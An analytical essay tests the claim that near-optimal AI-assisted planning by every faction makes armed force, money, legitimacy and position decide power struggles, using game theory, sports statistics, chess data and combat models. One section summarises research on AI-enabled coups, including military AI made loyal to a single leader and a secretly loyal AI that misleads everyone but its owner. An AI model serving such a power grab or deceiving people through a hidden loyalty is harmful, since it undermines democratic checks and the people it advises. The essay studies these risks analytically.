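# Whether Near-Optimal Play by All Sides Makes Structural Resources Decisive in Power Struggles

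## What the claim says and how to test it

A power struggle is a contest over who will hold an office, run a party, control an army or govern a country. Accounts of how such contests end usually cite both the rivals' resources and how they used them. The winner may have had more soldiers or money, but it may also have read the situation better, made a deal before its enemies thought of it, or been lucky.

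According to one argument, cleverness would stop deciding power struggles if every faction planned almost perfectly, for instance because each had a superhuman artificial intelligence (AI) as its adviser. No faction would blunder or outwit another, so whichever started with the most resources would win. This may well be true of some struggles, but the argument has several steps, and some are weaker than others.

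### The argument in steps

1. The outcome of a struggle for power depends on how skilfully each faction plans, on the resources each holds, and on chance.
2. If all factions play near-optimally, no skill gap remains between them.
3. So resources decide the outcome.
4. Incumbents (those already in power) and the already strong hold more resources than their challengers.
5. So near-optimal play by all sides favours incumbents and the already strong.

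Step 1 mostly just sorts the causes of an outcome into skill, resources and chance, and hardly anyone would deny it. But it wrongly suggests that these causes don't interact. A tank division, for example, is worth more to a commander who knows how to use it.

That matters for step 2, because better advisers for every faction close the gap in planning between the factions and also raise the level of planning they share. The argument rests on the gap, but the level can change how much a resource is worth. An extra knight rarely settles a chess game between beginners, who will lose more than that through later mistakes, but it nearly always settles one between grandmasters. In noughts and crosses, better play has the opposite effect. Moving first is an advantage among careless players, but it does not help when neither player makes mistakes, because every such game is a draw.

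Step 3 omits chance, which was included in step 1. The omission is harmless only if chance plays a small part. Step 3 also assumes that good plans on all sides cancel out and leave the balance of resources unchanged, but they might instead produce a bargain or an alliance of the weak against the strong.

Step 4 is an empirical claim, true of some incumbents and false of others. A president holds an office by definition, but may be short of money, widely despised and afraid of the army. "Incumbents" and "the already strong" therefore overlap less than the wording suggests.

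### What counts as a resource

Structural resources are what a faction holds before the struggle starts and cannot gain by planning alone. There are four kinds:

- Armed force is the people and weapons with which a faction can compel others. A general with three battalions camped outside the capital has a good deal of it.
- Money includes whatever money readily buys. A party that can pay for a month of television advertising has an advantage over one that can pay for leaflets.
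- Legitimacy is the readiness of others to obey a faction because they think it entitled to rule, or because they expect others to obey it. Tax officials who send the revenue to the certified winner of an election, with nobody threatening them, are responding to legitimacy.
- Position is an office or a place in an organisation that lets its holder give orders, set agendas or move first. A speaker of parliament who chooses which bills come to a vote has it, even with no troops and no fortune.

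The claim is testable only if it counts the resources each side held "before the struggle starts", because good planning can win more along the way. A rebel movement may raise funds, for example, or persuade a garrison to change sides. If that garrison counts among the rebels' resources because it was theirs by the end, the claim becomes impossible to refute, since whoever wins will turn out to have had more of something.

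### What counts as good play

Near-optimal play means choosing plans that no available alternative would improve on by much, given what the other sides do. In symbols, let *sᵢ* be the plan of faction *i*, let *s₋ᵢ* be the plans of everyone else, and let *uᵢ* be how well faction *i* can expect to do. The plan is near-optimal if, for every other plan *sᵢ′* open to that faction,

*uᵢ*(*sᵢ′*, *s₋ᵢ*) − *uᵢ*(*sᵢ*, *s₋ᵢ*) ≤ ε

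where ε is some small number. If the inequality holds for every faction with ε equal to zero, the plans form an equilibrium: a set of strategies, one for each side, from which no side gains by departing alone. Near-optimal play by everyone is therefore an approximate equilibrium.

The definition is weaker than it may sound. A faction can play near-optimally and lose, as a besieged garrison does when no relief is coming and every choice is bad. The definition covers only the plans open to a faction, so two equally skilled sides may have very unequal options. And the word "alone" means that two factions might still both gain by changing their plans together.

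A constant-sum contest is one in which one side's gain is always another's equal loss. With two sides, the payoffs *u₁* and *u₂* always add up to the same total. Two candidates for a single presidency are in such a contest if they care only about holding the office. Two armies fighting over a city that both hope to govern are not, because they can wreck the city and leave less for either to win.

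### Three readings of the conclusion

"Resources decide" can mean at least three things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

The explanatory reading is that differences in outcome follow differences in resources more closely when skill is equal than when it is unequal. The predictive reading is much stronger: when skill is equal, the better-resourced side almost always wins. The incumbent reading is that equal near-optimal play helps those already in power more than their challengers. This reading compares how incumbents do with equal planning and with unequal planning. An incumbent who wins 90% of the time under equal play is worse off if they won 95% of the time under unequal play.

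An invented example shows how the readings differ. Suppose a hundred towns each have a sitting mayor and one challenger. The mayor has more total resources, including those of the office, in 40 towns. The challenger has more in the other 60, perhaps because the big employers have turned against the town halls. At first the mayors have the better campaign managers, and they win 27 of the 40 towns where they have more resources and 33 of the 60 where they have fewer.

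Then every candidate gets the same near-perfect adviser. The candidate with more resources now wins 65% of the time, whether or not that candidate is the mayor. So the mayors hold 26 of the 40 towns where they have more resources and 21 of the rest.

| | Towns won by the better-resourced side | Towns won by the sitting mayor |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal advisers | 54 | 60 |
| Equal, near-perfect advisers | 65 | 47 |

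The explanatory reading holds in this example, since results track resources more closely than they did. The predictive reading fails, because the weaker side still wins 35 towns in a hundred. The incumbent reading gets the direction wrong, because the mayors lose 13 towns once they no longer have the superior campaigning that had helped keep them in office. Different numbers would give a different result, and incumbents would gain if they were rich but had clumsy campaign managers. The explanatory reading therefore does not imply the other two, though it is easy to accept it and come away believing the incumbent reading as well.

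### Where the question comes from

The question arises most directly from a worry about the opposite situation, in which only one faction has the superhuman planner. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe that worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, including strategic planning. They are concerned that a few people, most likely company executives or senior officials, could gain exclusive access to it.

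They think access could narrow in two ways. The number of projects at the frontier may shrink because costs rise, because AI speeds up its own development and lets the leading project extend its lead, or because a government merges the projects into one. Within each project, fewer people may have full use of the best systems. Companies will restrict capabilities they consider dangerous, while a chief executive or head of state may be able to demand an exemption. And once AI does the research, the many researchers who now need access will no longer need it. In the extreme case, one person has millions of superintelligent systems helping with the plan.

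Forethought's examples of what such a person could do with superior strategy are mostly ordinary politics done extremely well: winning elections by large margins, choosing the right allies and deals, finding legal loopholes, and dismantling checks and balances while keeping deniability. Forethought acknowledges that the size of the advantage is uncertain. A huge number of expert-level workers would clearly be formidable at developing technology, but extra workers seem to help less with strategy and persuasion, so it is harder to infer what superhuman ability in those areas would amount to.

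Davidson was more cautious still in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He expected AI to become skilled at strategic planning somewhat later than at coding and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers automatically. He thought a leader who had powerful AI and could deny it to opponents would gain a big strategic advantage, but he found it much less clear that exclusive access alone would be enough for a head of state to stage a coup. He thought the most obvious use for it would be to get advice on how to fill the army and the government with AI systems loyal to the leader.

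Davidson also described a route that doesn't need a brilliant adviser. During a military build-up, a head of state insists that the new military AI must obey the commander-in-chief, and has enough political power to get his way. The strategy is obvious to everyone, including his opponents. When the interviewer asked whether those opponents could substitute their own AI, Davidson answered that their systems could analyse and recommend but would lack the formal authority to act. The head of state's advantage comes from his position, which makes this the best support in the interview for the idea that a structural resource can decide a struggle whatever the quality of the planning. However, it depends on the office being strong enough to push the change through.

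To remedy exclusive access, Forethought proposes sharing strategic capabilities with the public wherever possible. Where that would be too disruptive, developers should still give a wide circle the same level of access as the head of state and the company's executives. This circle should include the developers' own employees and board members, auditors, and representatives of all political parties and foreign governments. Forethought reasons that if everyone had the capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because the various actors could keep one another in check.

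If the sharing happens, the three authors expect mutual restraint, while the argument from equal skill points to victory for whoever has the troops, the money and the offices. Both forecasts could come true in the same country, because sharing could remove the advantage in skill of a small group that has little else, yet barely weaken a ruler whose strength never came from skill.

People with access to the same model can also still differ in skill. Forethought notes that a few might hold most of the computing power needed to get the best results from it. Money would then buy better planning, and the skill gap would return. A system with a hidden loyalty could give its owner honest advice and mislead everybody else. So step 2 of the argument sounds true by definition but needs checking in any real case.

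The online essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes a closely related argument about artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do. It argues that money is currently surprisingly bad at buying talent, because outstanding people are rare, hard for outsiders to recognise, and often uninterested in being bought. For example, the rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had much better funding for most of its history, but SpaceX left it far behind. AI talent, however, can be copied for anyone who can pay for the computers. The essay concludes that those who hold capital when AI replaces human labour would keep a permanent advantage, and upstarts would not defeat them.

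This mechanism differs from the one in steps 1 to 5. There, everyone plans equally well and resources matter for their other uses, whereas in the essay the rich buy the planning skill itself. Both mechanisms imply poor prospects for newcomers. However, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes more tentative claims about politics than about business or science. It suggests that politics may be the field least affected, since most people will probably want a human in the job, and it leaves open whether incumbents would gain. AI may make campaigning cheaper, which lowers the barrier for challengers, but if expensive AI is meaningfully better than cheap AI, the advantage returns to those with money. The essay also leaves open whether coups would become easier. Control over an automated army would be more centralised, which makes a takeover easier, but also more tightly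 specified in code, which may make it harder.

### The checks, in order

Someone who has to judge the argument, in general or for a particular struggle, can take it through seven checks.

1. Estimate how much of the outcome unequal skill explains now, because closing a small gap cannot change much.
2. Work out what kind of contest it is: a fight over a fixed prize, or one in which the sides can bargain, threaten or choose how hard to fight.
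3. Count the factions, since with three or more the weaker ones may combine against the strongest.
4. Find out how far each side's power rests on what people expect other people to do, which is where legitimacy can shift fastest.
5. Estimate how much chance would remain after everyone had planned as well as they could.
6. Consider whether anyone could list the possible moves in advance, because the whole idea of a near-optimal plan assumes a known set of alternatives.
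7. Compare the answers with the record of coups, wars, uprisings and election campaigns, paying most attention to cases in which the two sides planned about equally well.

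## How much of the outcome depends on unequal skill

To estimate how much of the outcome unequal skill explains now, one can borrow a method from statistics, which is to split up the variance, a measure of how widely results spread around their average. (It is the square of the standard deviation.) Imagine a large set of past two-sided struggles, with a score for each that records how far one side finished ahead. If resources, skill and chance simply add up, and none of them tends to go with another, then

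variance of the score = variance due to resources + variance due to skill + variance due to chance

Writers on sport and investing usually leave out resources. The online article *How to separate luck and skill*, for example, gives the observed variance as the variance of skill plus the variance of luck. Hedge Fund Alpha, an investment site, illustrates this with two jars of numbered cards, one for skill and one for luck. Each player draws a card from each jar, and the result is the sum. A struggle for power needs a third jar for resources, and if everyone plays near-optimally, every card in the skill jar has the same number.

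### The paradox of skill

The best-known example of what happens next comes from baseball. In 1941 Ted Williams batted .406, meaning he made a hit in about 41% of his official attempts. Nobody in the two major leagues of his day has reached .400 since. Such averages were once fairly common. Miceli (2005), in *Minimum Quality Standards in Baseball*, counted 35, 22 of them before 1901. Yet hitters as a group have not got worse. The league average was .259 both in 1876–1890, when twelve players passed .400, and in the 1980s, when none did.

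The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould concluded that the spread in batting averages had shrunk. Pitchers, fielders and hitters had all improved, so the best hitters had fewer weak opponents to exploit. Baseball Prospectus' *The Myth of the Golden Age* reports that an average of .400 was 2.7 standard deviations above that of a typical regular player in the 1920s and 3.98 above it in the 1990s. If averages follow a bell curve, a regular player's chance of hitting .400 in a season fell from about one in 290 to about one in 29,000.

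Miceli explains this slightly differently, saying that better scouting kept weak players out of the league while the best players stayed as good as before. This is the closer parallel to giving politicians advisers, because a politician who has been winning by outwitting clumsy rivals would lose that edge without planning any worse.

The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin turned Gould's observation into a general rule, the "paradox of skill". In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he explained that luck becomes more important as skill improves, because the differences in skill get smaller. Olympic marathon times show this narrowing. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Luck versus Skill in Investing* (2012), a review of his book, the men's winning time fell by about 25 minutes between 1932 and 2008, while the gap between the winner and the runner in 20th place fell from 40 minutes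 to 9. These times show that differences in skill have shrunk, but they don't show that luck now matters more. According to the blog article *Michael Mauboussin*, though, Mauboussin also found in the book that luck's contribution had risen steadily in most sports, with basketball an exception.

Luck explains more of the results when competitors' skill levels converge, not whenever skill rises. If one runner improved enormously and the rest did not improve, skill would explain more of the results than before.

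### Resources gain as well as chance

The paradox of skill is that luck accounts for more of the result as competitors become equally skilled. In sport, little except luck remains once skill has converged, because the rules remove many of the other differences: both baseball teams field nine players, and all marathon runners cover the same course. In a struggle for power, differences in resources, such as the number of soldiers, remain too. When differences in skill disappear, the shares of the outcome due to resources and to chance rise in the same proportion, so the paradox does not count against the idea that resources decide.

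Suppose the variances due to resources, skill and chance are 1, 4 and 1. Resources and chance then each account for a sixth of the total. If all sides are equally skilled, the skill variance is zero and each accounts for half, so both shares triple. The ratio of resources to chance doesn't change, and with skill equal, that ratio determines how often the side with more resources wins.

A small model makes this concrete. The stronger side leads by 1 unit of resources. In each struggle the skill gap adds or subtracts a random amount with standard deviation *s*, and chance adds or subtracts another with standard deviation *l*. Both amounts follow bell curves centred on zero, so neither side has the better planners on average. The stronger side wins if its lead survives both disturbances, and the probability of that is

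Φ(1/√(*s*² + *l*²))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

| | Stronger side wins, unequal skill (*s* = 2) | Stronger side wins, equal skill (*s* = 0) | Resources' share of variance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little chance (*l* = 1) | 67% | 84% | 17%, then 50% |
| Much chance (*l* = 3) | 61% | 63% | 7%, then 10% |

Closing the same skill gap makes a large difference in the row where chance is small, but hardly anyone watching would notice it in the row where chance is large. In both rows, the explanatory reading holds and the predictive reading fails. If "almost always" means 95% of the time, the stronger side needs a lead of about 1.64 times *l* to win that often, even when both sides plan equally well. A later section discusses how large *l* is likely to be in politics. The contestants can also partly choose it. Mauboussin advises favourites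 to simplify a contest and underdogs to complicate it, and in this model an underdog that raises *l* from 1 to 3 improves its chances from 16% to 37%.

The model assumes that skill is unrelated to resources, which is often false. Suppose the stronger side also plans better, by 1 unit on average, because it can hire better people. With *l* = 3, it wins 71% of the time, but only 63% if both sides plan equally well. With *l* = 1, planning equally well raises its win rate from 81% to 84%. Equal advisers can therefore hurt the stronger side, as they hurt the mayors in the invented example, so anyone judging a real case needs to know which side has been more skilled.

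### Estimating the share of skill in practice

The role of unequal skill is fairly easy to estimate in a sports league. If each team played 100 games and every game were a coin toss, the teams' winning percentages would have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the actual standard deviation is 8 points, chance accounts for about 39% of the variance (5²/8²), and lasting differences between the teams account for the rest. *Luck is Hard to Beat* (2017) compared 198 basketball, soccer, volleyball and handball leagues with pure luck, using a more refined method.

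Power struggles aren't repeated like games in a season, so skill in them is hard to measure directly. *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* (Jerdee and Newman, 2023) may come closest. It fits a single model to wins and losses in games, sports, and human and animal hierarchies. The social hierarchies tended to be "deep", with many distinct levels between top and bottom, but even big underdogs sometimes won. Sports and games had fewer levels, and most showed few upsets beyond those this would predict. A fight over who runs a party is probably more like a social hierarchy than a sports league. If so, we should expect large, lasting differences between contenders and a real chance of an upset.

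However, "lasting differences" include resources as well as skill. A faction that wins year after year may be shrewd, or it may own the television stations, and its record of wins isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations. Better evidence comes from cases where the planner changes but the resources stay the same, such as a party that replaces its campaign chief or an army that gets a new commander halfway through a war. If results barely change, the skill gap probably had little effect on them. These cases never isolate skill perfectly, since parties tend to replace campaign chiefs when other things are going wrong too.

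Mauboussin warns, according to Advisor Perspectives, that people who acknowledge luck before an event tend to forget it once they know the result. A history centered on the winner's cunning will therefore usually overstate how much skill mattered, and so how much would change if all sides were equally skilled.

### Equal skill is not the same as high skill

The argument so far depends on the gap in skill, *s*, which is zero for two equally bad planners as well as for two equally good ones. If equal skill were enough to make resources decisive, resources would already decide every struggle between equally incompetent factions. That leaves the question of what a high shared level of skill would add.

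Near-perfect advice for everyone would certainly remove blunders. Two equally poor planners make their mistakes at different times, and luck largely decides whose mistake is fatal. Suppose, in the model above, that outside events contribute a chance variance of 1 and that each side's mistakes add a random amount with standard deviation 2. The total chance variance is then 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, so *l* is 3 and the stronger side wins 63% of the time. If both sides stop making mistakes, *l* falls to 1 and the stronger side wins 84% of the time, even though the two sides were equally skilled throughout. This is probably the best reason to think that such advice would have an effect that equal skill alone would not.

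AI bargaining offers a small illustration. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested models of different capability in supply-chain negotiations. At least one party took a loss in 22.4% of the deals agreed by the weakest group, 0.6% of those agreed by the middle group, and none of those agreed by the strongest.

However, good play does not always remove chance. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to choose at random, so the result between two good players is pure luck, even though the game involves no dice or other outside chance events. *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games* (2020) uses the game to show that defining luck as only outside events is too narrow.

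A higher level of play can also change how much a lead is worth, as with the extra knight in chess. *Sliding-Scale Problems* (2018) describes data from over 100,000 moves in games between players rated about 2000, roughly strong amateurs. At that level, an extra pawn is worth the same as 150 extra rating points, which give an expected score of about 70%, counting a draw as half a win. A 150-point advantage gives the same expected score at every level, but an extra pawn is worth more as the level of play rises, and for a world champion it is usually enough to win.

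Smaller leads may shrink to almost nothing. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) had the chess program AlphaZero play itself. White, who moves first, scored 51.8% when each move took one second. When each move took one minute, White scored 50.8% and more games ended in draws. *Fairer Chess* (2021) points out that White won almost six out of seven of the AlphaZero games that had a winner. But so few games had a winner that moving first was worth little overall.

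Correspondence chess players have days or weeks for each move and may generally consult chess programs, so their games come closest to a contest in which everyone has a superhuman adviser. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, reports that about 95% of games between the top-rated players end in a draw. He attributes this largely to the programs, because a meaningful advantage is exceedingly hard to gain when both sides choose near-optimal moves.

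In chess, then, very good play seems to create something like a threshold. A large enough lead wins nearly every time, and a smaller one leads only to a draw. If politics works this way at all, the stronger side's prospects depend heavily on whether its lead is above the threshold, which may be hard to tell in advance. They also depend on what happens after a draw. Chess players split the point, but a prime minister stays in office when a vote of no confidence fails. More stalemates could therefore help incumbents who have no large lead in anything. Elections to a single post, however, nearly always produce a winner.

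### Can skill be equal when money buys it?

Free advice available to everyone may leave the ranking of players largely unchanged. In September 2020 the free chess program Stockfish improved sharply when its developers added a neural network to evaluate positions. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, examined 3.9 million face-to-face tournament games from before and after the change. The share of draws rose from about 24% to about 28%, and it also rose in repeat meetings between the same two players. One would expect this if players had improved, although the data don't record who used the program. Weaker players seem to have gained more. Judged by their share of draws, players rated 1700 now resembled those previously rated 1906, while players rated 2000 resembled those previously rated 2144. Even so, the players' rankings changed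 no faster than before.

One likely reason is that the players could study with the program at home but could not consult it during games. A faction might be in a similar position if its adviser drafts an excellent plan but tired, frightened people have to carry it out. A good part of the skill gap would then remain. Continuous access may not close the gap either. Lower-rated correspondence players draw far less often than the top ones, even though the rules generally let them use programs too.

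When factions have different advisers, a gap in skill can reopen without anyone noticing. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI models bargained over the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. In two of the four runs, each person was randomly assigned either a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, or a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. The strong model got $2.68 more for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the average price was about $20. Telling a model to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. People rated the fairness of their deals almost identically whichever model had represented them, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. These were colleagues selling things like bicycles and ping-pong balls, so we can't infer from the price differences how much a stronger adviser would help in a coup. But a faction could easily be wrong in believing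 that its adviser is as good as its rivals'.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that buyers with weaker agents lost money to sellers with stronger ones. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) warns that people with resources could dominate others through better agents, and lists two proposed remedies: a basic agent for everyone, and credentials that let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. A basic agent might help a poor faction. Credentials suit a marketplace, where a buyer can walk away, but an opposition party can't refuse to face a government that has a better model.

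At the end of 2026, a faction without access to the best commercial systems could still use an open-weight model as its adviser, meaning one whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, a gap it compared to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag depends on the task. Epoch's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 finding of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The online analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones, so public tests probably overstate how capable the open models are.

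These lags are measured between released models. A developer has its newest model before its customers do and need not release it, so anyone inside the company, or able to give it orders, may have a larger lead than these figures show. The lags are also averages over months, whereas a coup can be over in a night, which leaves a faction that starts half a year behind no time to catch up.

A faction that can pay for more computing can also run a model for longer, or run many copies at once, and so examine more plans and more replies to each. A single task can cost little. Epoch reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone with serious political ambitions could pay that, but a government could pay for ten thousand such jobs and a student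 movement perhaps for only ten.

Extra months and extra computing matter less if the cheaper adviser's plan is already close to the best possible one. Gould thought baseball players were close to a limit of human ability, and near a limit an older model may be almost as good as a new one. If political strategy has no such limit within reach, the richer side can keep buying an advantage for as long as it can pay.

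In that case skill never becomes equal, so step 2 of the argument fails, but the argument's conclusion about resources gets stronger. Suppose that in the model each unit of resources also buys half a unit of better planning. The stronger side's lead grows from 1 to 1.5. With no other gap in skill, it wins 93% of the time instead of 84% when chance is small, and 69% instead of 63% when chance is large. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes this mechanism, which favors money above all, along with any position that gives its holder access to unreleased models. Legitimacy does not pay for computing, so the mechanism would help a billionaire challenging a popular president whose treasury is empty.

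## Two sides fighting over a fixed prize

If both sides plan equally well, resources are most likely to decide the outcome in a constant-sum contest between two factions. Neither can gain from a deal, because whatever one wins the other loses, and the weaker one has nobody else to recruit. Many coups come close to this, since one group ends up in office and the other in prison or exile.

### What each side can guarantee

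In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which covers two-sided constant-sum contests in which each side has a finite list of plans. A side can pick one plan outright or use a mixed strategy, which means giving each plan a probability and picking one at random with those probabilities.

Let *Aᵢⱼ* be the challenger's chance of winning with plan *i* when the defender uses plan *j*. If the challenger chooses among plans with probabilities *p* and the defender with probabilities *q*, the challenger's overall chance of winning is

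*E*(*p*, *q*) = Σ *pᵢ* *Aᵢⱼ* *qⱼ*

where the sum runs over every pair of plans. According to the theorem,

max over *p* of [min over *q* of *E*(*p*, *q*)] = min over *q* of [max over *p* of *E*(*p*, *q*)] = *v*

On the left, the challenger commits to *p* and the defender, knowing *p*, picks the best reply. In the middle, the defender commits first. Nobody gains by committing first, so the left side can't be larger than the middle. Von Neumann proved that the two are equal, and their common size, *v*, is the value of the game.

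Each side can therefore guarantee itself the value without knowing the other's intentions. A rebel council with a perfect adviser can win with probability at least *v* however good the government's adviser is, and it will do better if the government makes a mistake that the council's plan happens to exploit.

The guarantee also holds approximately for near-optimal play. Whatever the defender does, some reply gives the challenger at least *v*. A challenger whose plan is within ε of the best reply therefore gets at least *v* − ε, and by the same reasoning a near-optimal defender limits the challenger to at most *v* + ε. The guarantee does not extend to contests that are not constant-sum, because they can have several equilibria with different winners.

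So step 3 of the argument is nearly right in this setting. Once both sides play near-optimally, the odds depend only on the table of chances, *A*, and not on anyone's cleverness. But the table depends on the rules of the contest, the terrain and the available weapons as well as on resources. A capital on an island is easier to defend than one on a plain, regardless of who holds it or how rich they are.

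### A challenger with two targets

The value of a game can be a certain win, as it would be for a grandmaster with an extra knight, or a draw, as in noughts and crosses. It can also be a probability. Suppose a colonel has enough loyal troops to storm either the presidential palace or the broadcasting station, and the president has one reliable regiment, which can guard either. The colonel's chances of taking power are as follows.

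| | President guards the palace | President guards the station |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel attacks the palace | 20% | 80% |
| Colonel attacks the station | 40% | 10% |

The palace is the better target if the regiment is elsewhere, but if the president knew the colonel would attack it, the regiment would be there and the attack would succeed only 20% of the time. A predictable attack on the station would succeed only 10% of the time. The colonel does better by choosing at random. If the colonel attacks the palace with probability *p*, the chance of success is 0.2*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) when the president guards the palace and 0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) when the president guards the station. Both equal 33% when *p* is one third. The president can hold the colonel to the same 33% by guarding the palace with probability 7/9.

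Now give the president more and better troops.

| | President guards the palace | President guards the station |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel attacks the palace | 10% | 60% |
| Colonel attacks the station | 30% | 5% |

By the same calculation, the extra troops lower the colonel's chance of winning by ten percentage points, to 23%. The outcome still depends on luck, both in the fighting and in whether the regiment is in the right place. With the original troops, the regiment is in the right place 41% of the time. The colonel then wins 16% of the time, compared with 45% when it is in the wrong place. Neither side can remove this luck by planning, because a side that stopped randomising would become predictable.

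Unequal skill could have changed the odds more than the troops did. With the original troops, a colonel facing a president who always guards the palace wins 40% of the time, while a colonel whose plan to attack the station leaks wins 10% of the time. Perfect play on both sides eliminates such cases. Across many such coups, the remaining differences in success would come from the table, including the troops, as the explanatory reading predicts.

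The predictive reading requires a far more lopsided table. To hold the colonel's chance of success to 5%, the president would have to cut all four chances in the table to 15% of their original values. Even an unguarded palace would then fall only 12% of the time, so the president would hardly need the regiment.

As with the mayors, whether the incumbent reading holds depends on which side used to plan better. If presidents had always guarded the palace and colonels had exploited this, equal play would raise the presidents' success rate from 60% to 67%. If colonels had kept leaking their plans to attack the station, equal play would lower the presidents' rate from 90% to 67%.

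### Battles that numbers settle

A well-known model of warfare gives resources a much larger role. During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote down equations for two forces that shoot at each other until one is gone. Let *r* and *b* be the number of soldiers left on the red and blue sides, and let α and β be the rates at which a single red or blue soldier puts enemies out of action. Then red loses soldiers at the rate β*b*, and blue loses them at the rate α*r*. It follows that

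α*r*² − β*b*²

stays the same throughout the battle. The side whose quality multiplied by the square of its numbers is larger will therefore win. This is Lanchester's square law.

If 1,000 soldiers fight 800 of equal quality to the finish, the larger side wins with √(1,000² − 800²) = 600 survivors, losing half as many soldiers as the smaller side. The smaller side would need soldiers about (1,000/800)² ≈ 1.56 times as effective to draw level. The advantage in numbers is squared because extra soldiers fire more shots and give the enemy more targets to get through.

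The square law suits aimed fire at a distance. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) applies it to direct-fire engagements, and applies linear laws, which give less weight to numbers, to ancient hand-to-hand fighting and modern indirect fire. Under a linear law, the 1,000 soldiers would finish with only 200 survivors, and the smaller side would need to be only 1.25 times as effective per soldier to match the larger one. Under either law, the side that starts with the advantage keeps it throughout if neither side is reinforced and each side's effectiveness stays constant, so even the predictive reading is always true within these models.

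The equations also assume that everyone on both sides fights at once, but planning can change that. Suppose the 800 catch the 1,000 in two separate halves. They beat the first 500 with about 624 soldiers left, then beat the other 500 with about 374 left. Under the square law, the larger army would have won easily if its commander had kept it together. A near-optimal commander would avoid that blunder, so the army's extra numbers, like the extra knight in chess, would be worth more.

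But Lanchester's equations leave out chance. According to *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019), this is a defect when the sides are closely matched, because random fluctuations will eventually give one of them a decisive advantage. The version that includes chance is called the OK Corral model, after the 1881 gunfight.

*Discrete Lanchester attrition models* (2024) describes a simple probabilistic version of Lanchester's equations, with two fleets of equally good battleships. If red has *r* ships left and blue has *b*, the next ship to sink is red with probability *b*/(*r* + *b*), and the fleet that sinks all the enemy's ships wins. At a fixed ratio of five to four, the larger fleet wins more often as both fleets grow. Five ships beat four about 72% of the time, ten beat eight 79% of the time, and fifty beat forty 97% of the time. With 1,000 ships against 800,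 the larger fleet practically always wins, as in the original equations.

Good and bad luck tend to cancel out in a battle when each side has many units that it can lose separately. An army in a long civil war may have thousands of such units, while a coup may depend on five battalions, each of which changes sides as a block when its commander does. Lanchester's law is therefore a better guide to a long war of attrition than to a coup, even if the ratio of troops is the same.

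### Struggles with many rounds

Luck can also cancel out over time. *Stake-governed tug-of-war and the biased infinity Laplacian* (Fu, Hammond and Pete, 2026) studies a game in which two players move a counter around a board, each trying to bring it to a different edge. Each starts with a fixed budget that has to last the whole game. On every turn, both players stake part of what they have left, and neither gets the stake back. A player who puts up 60% of the total stake has a 60% chance of moving the counter. Money left over at the end is worthless.

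Under optimal play, both players always stake the same proportion of their remaining funds, so the ratio between their budgets never changes, and neither gains by saving money early to outspend the other later. This is partly because each player can match the other's stakes in proportion to their budgets. If the richer player's stakes are predictable, a player with 800 units against 1,000 can always stake four-fifths as much, which keeps the ratio steady and wins four turns in nine. The richer player can do the same in reverse and win the other five.

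On a straight track with the counter in the middle, this result implies that the richer player wins with probability 1.25*ᵐ*/(1 + 1.25*ᵐ*), where *m* is the number of steps to each end.

| Steps from the middle to each end | Player with 1,000 units beats player with 800 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 14 | 96% |

A modest lead in money barely matters if one turn decides the contest, but it is nearly decisive if the winner has to get 14 steps ahead. This gives a weaker faction reason to seek a single decisive clash and a stronger one reason to drag the struggle out.

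Fu and colleagues proved their result only for certain branching boards (a straight track is the simplest) and for a slow version of the game, in which a random draw cancels most moves after the players have staked. Without these cancellations, a player may do better by staking everything on a turn that could end the game. The solution fails, for instance, when the weaker player is one step from winning. So the option to stake everything can have value that the ratio of budgets doesn't capture.

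The rule for converting money into moves matters even more. Fu and colleagues also describe Richman games, in which the higher bidder always wins the turn and pays the bid to the opponent. Each starting position has a threshold, and a player whose share of the total money is above it can win almost surely. The threshold is one half in the middle of a straight track. A player with 1,000 units against 800 would therefore win from there practically every time, even on a track where the lottery rule gives that player only a 56% chance.

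A useful question about a real struggle is therefore whether having slightly more of a resource slightly improves a side's chance of winning or wins the whole round. Spending on election advertising probably works more like a lottery, since a party that spends 10% more than its rival can easily lose. A vote in a party's central committee is closer to an auction, because a majority of one wins just as a majority of thirty does.

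### Why a majority gets only its share

A more general result also relies on copying. In *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, Jessica Taylor asked how much a large group of players can secure if it knows little about the world but knows what its opponents are doing. In a unit-sum game, every player chooses an action and receives a nonnegative share of a total of 1. Taylor assumed that the game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swapped actions, they would also swap shares.

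Her main theorem covers any coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1. Given the other side's strategy, such a coalition can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total on average, whatever the unknown facts about the world are.

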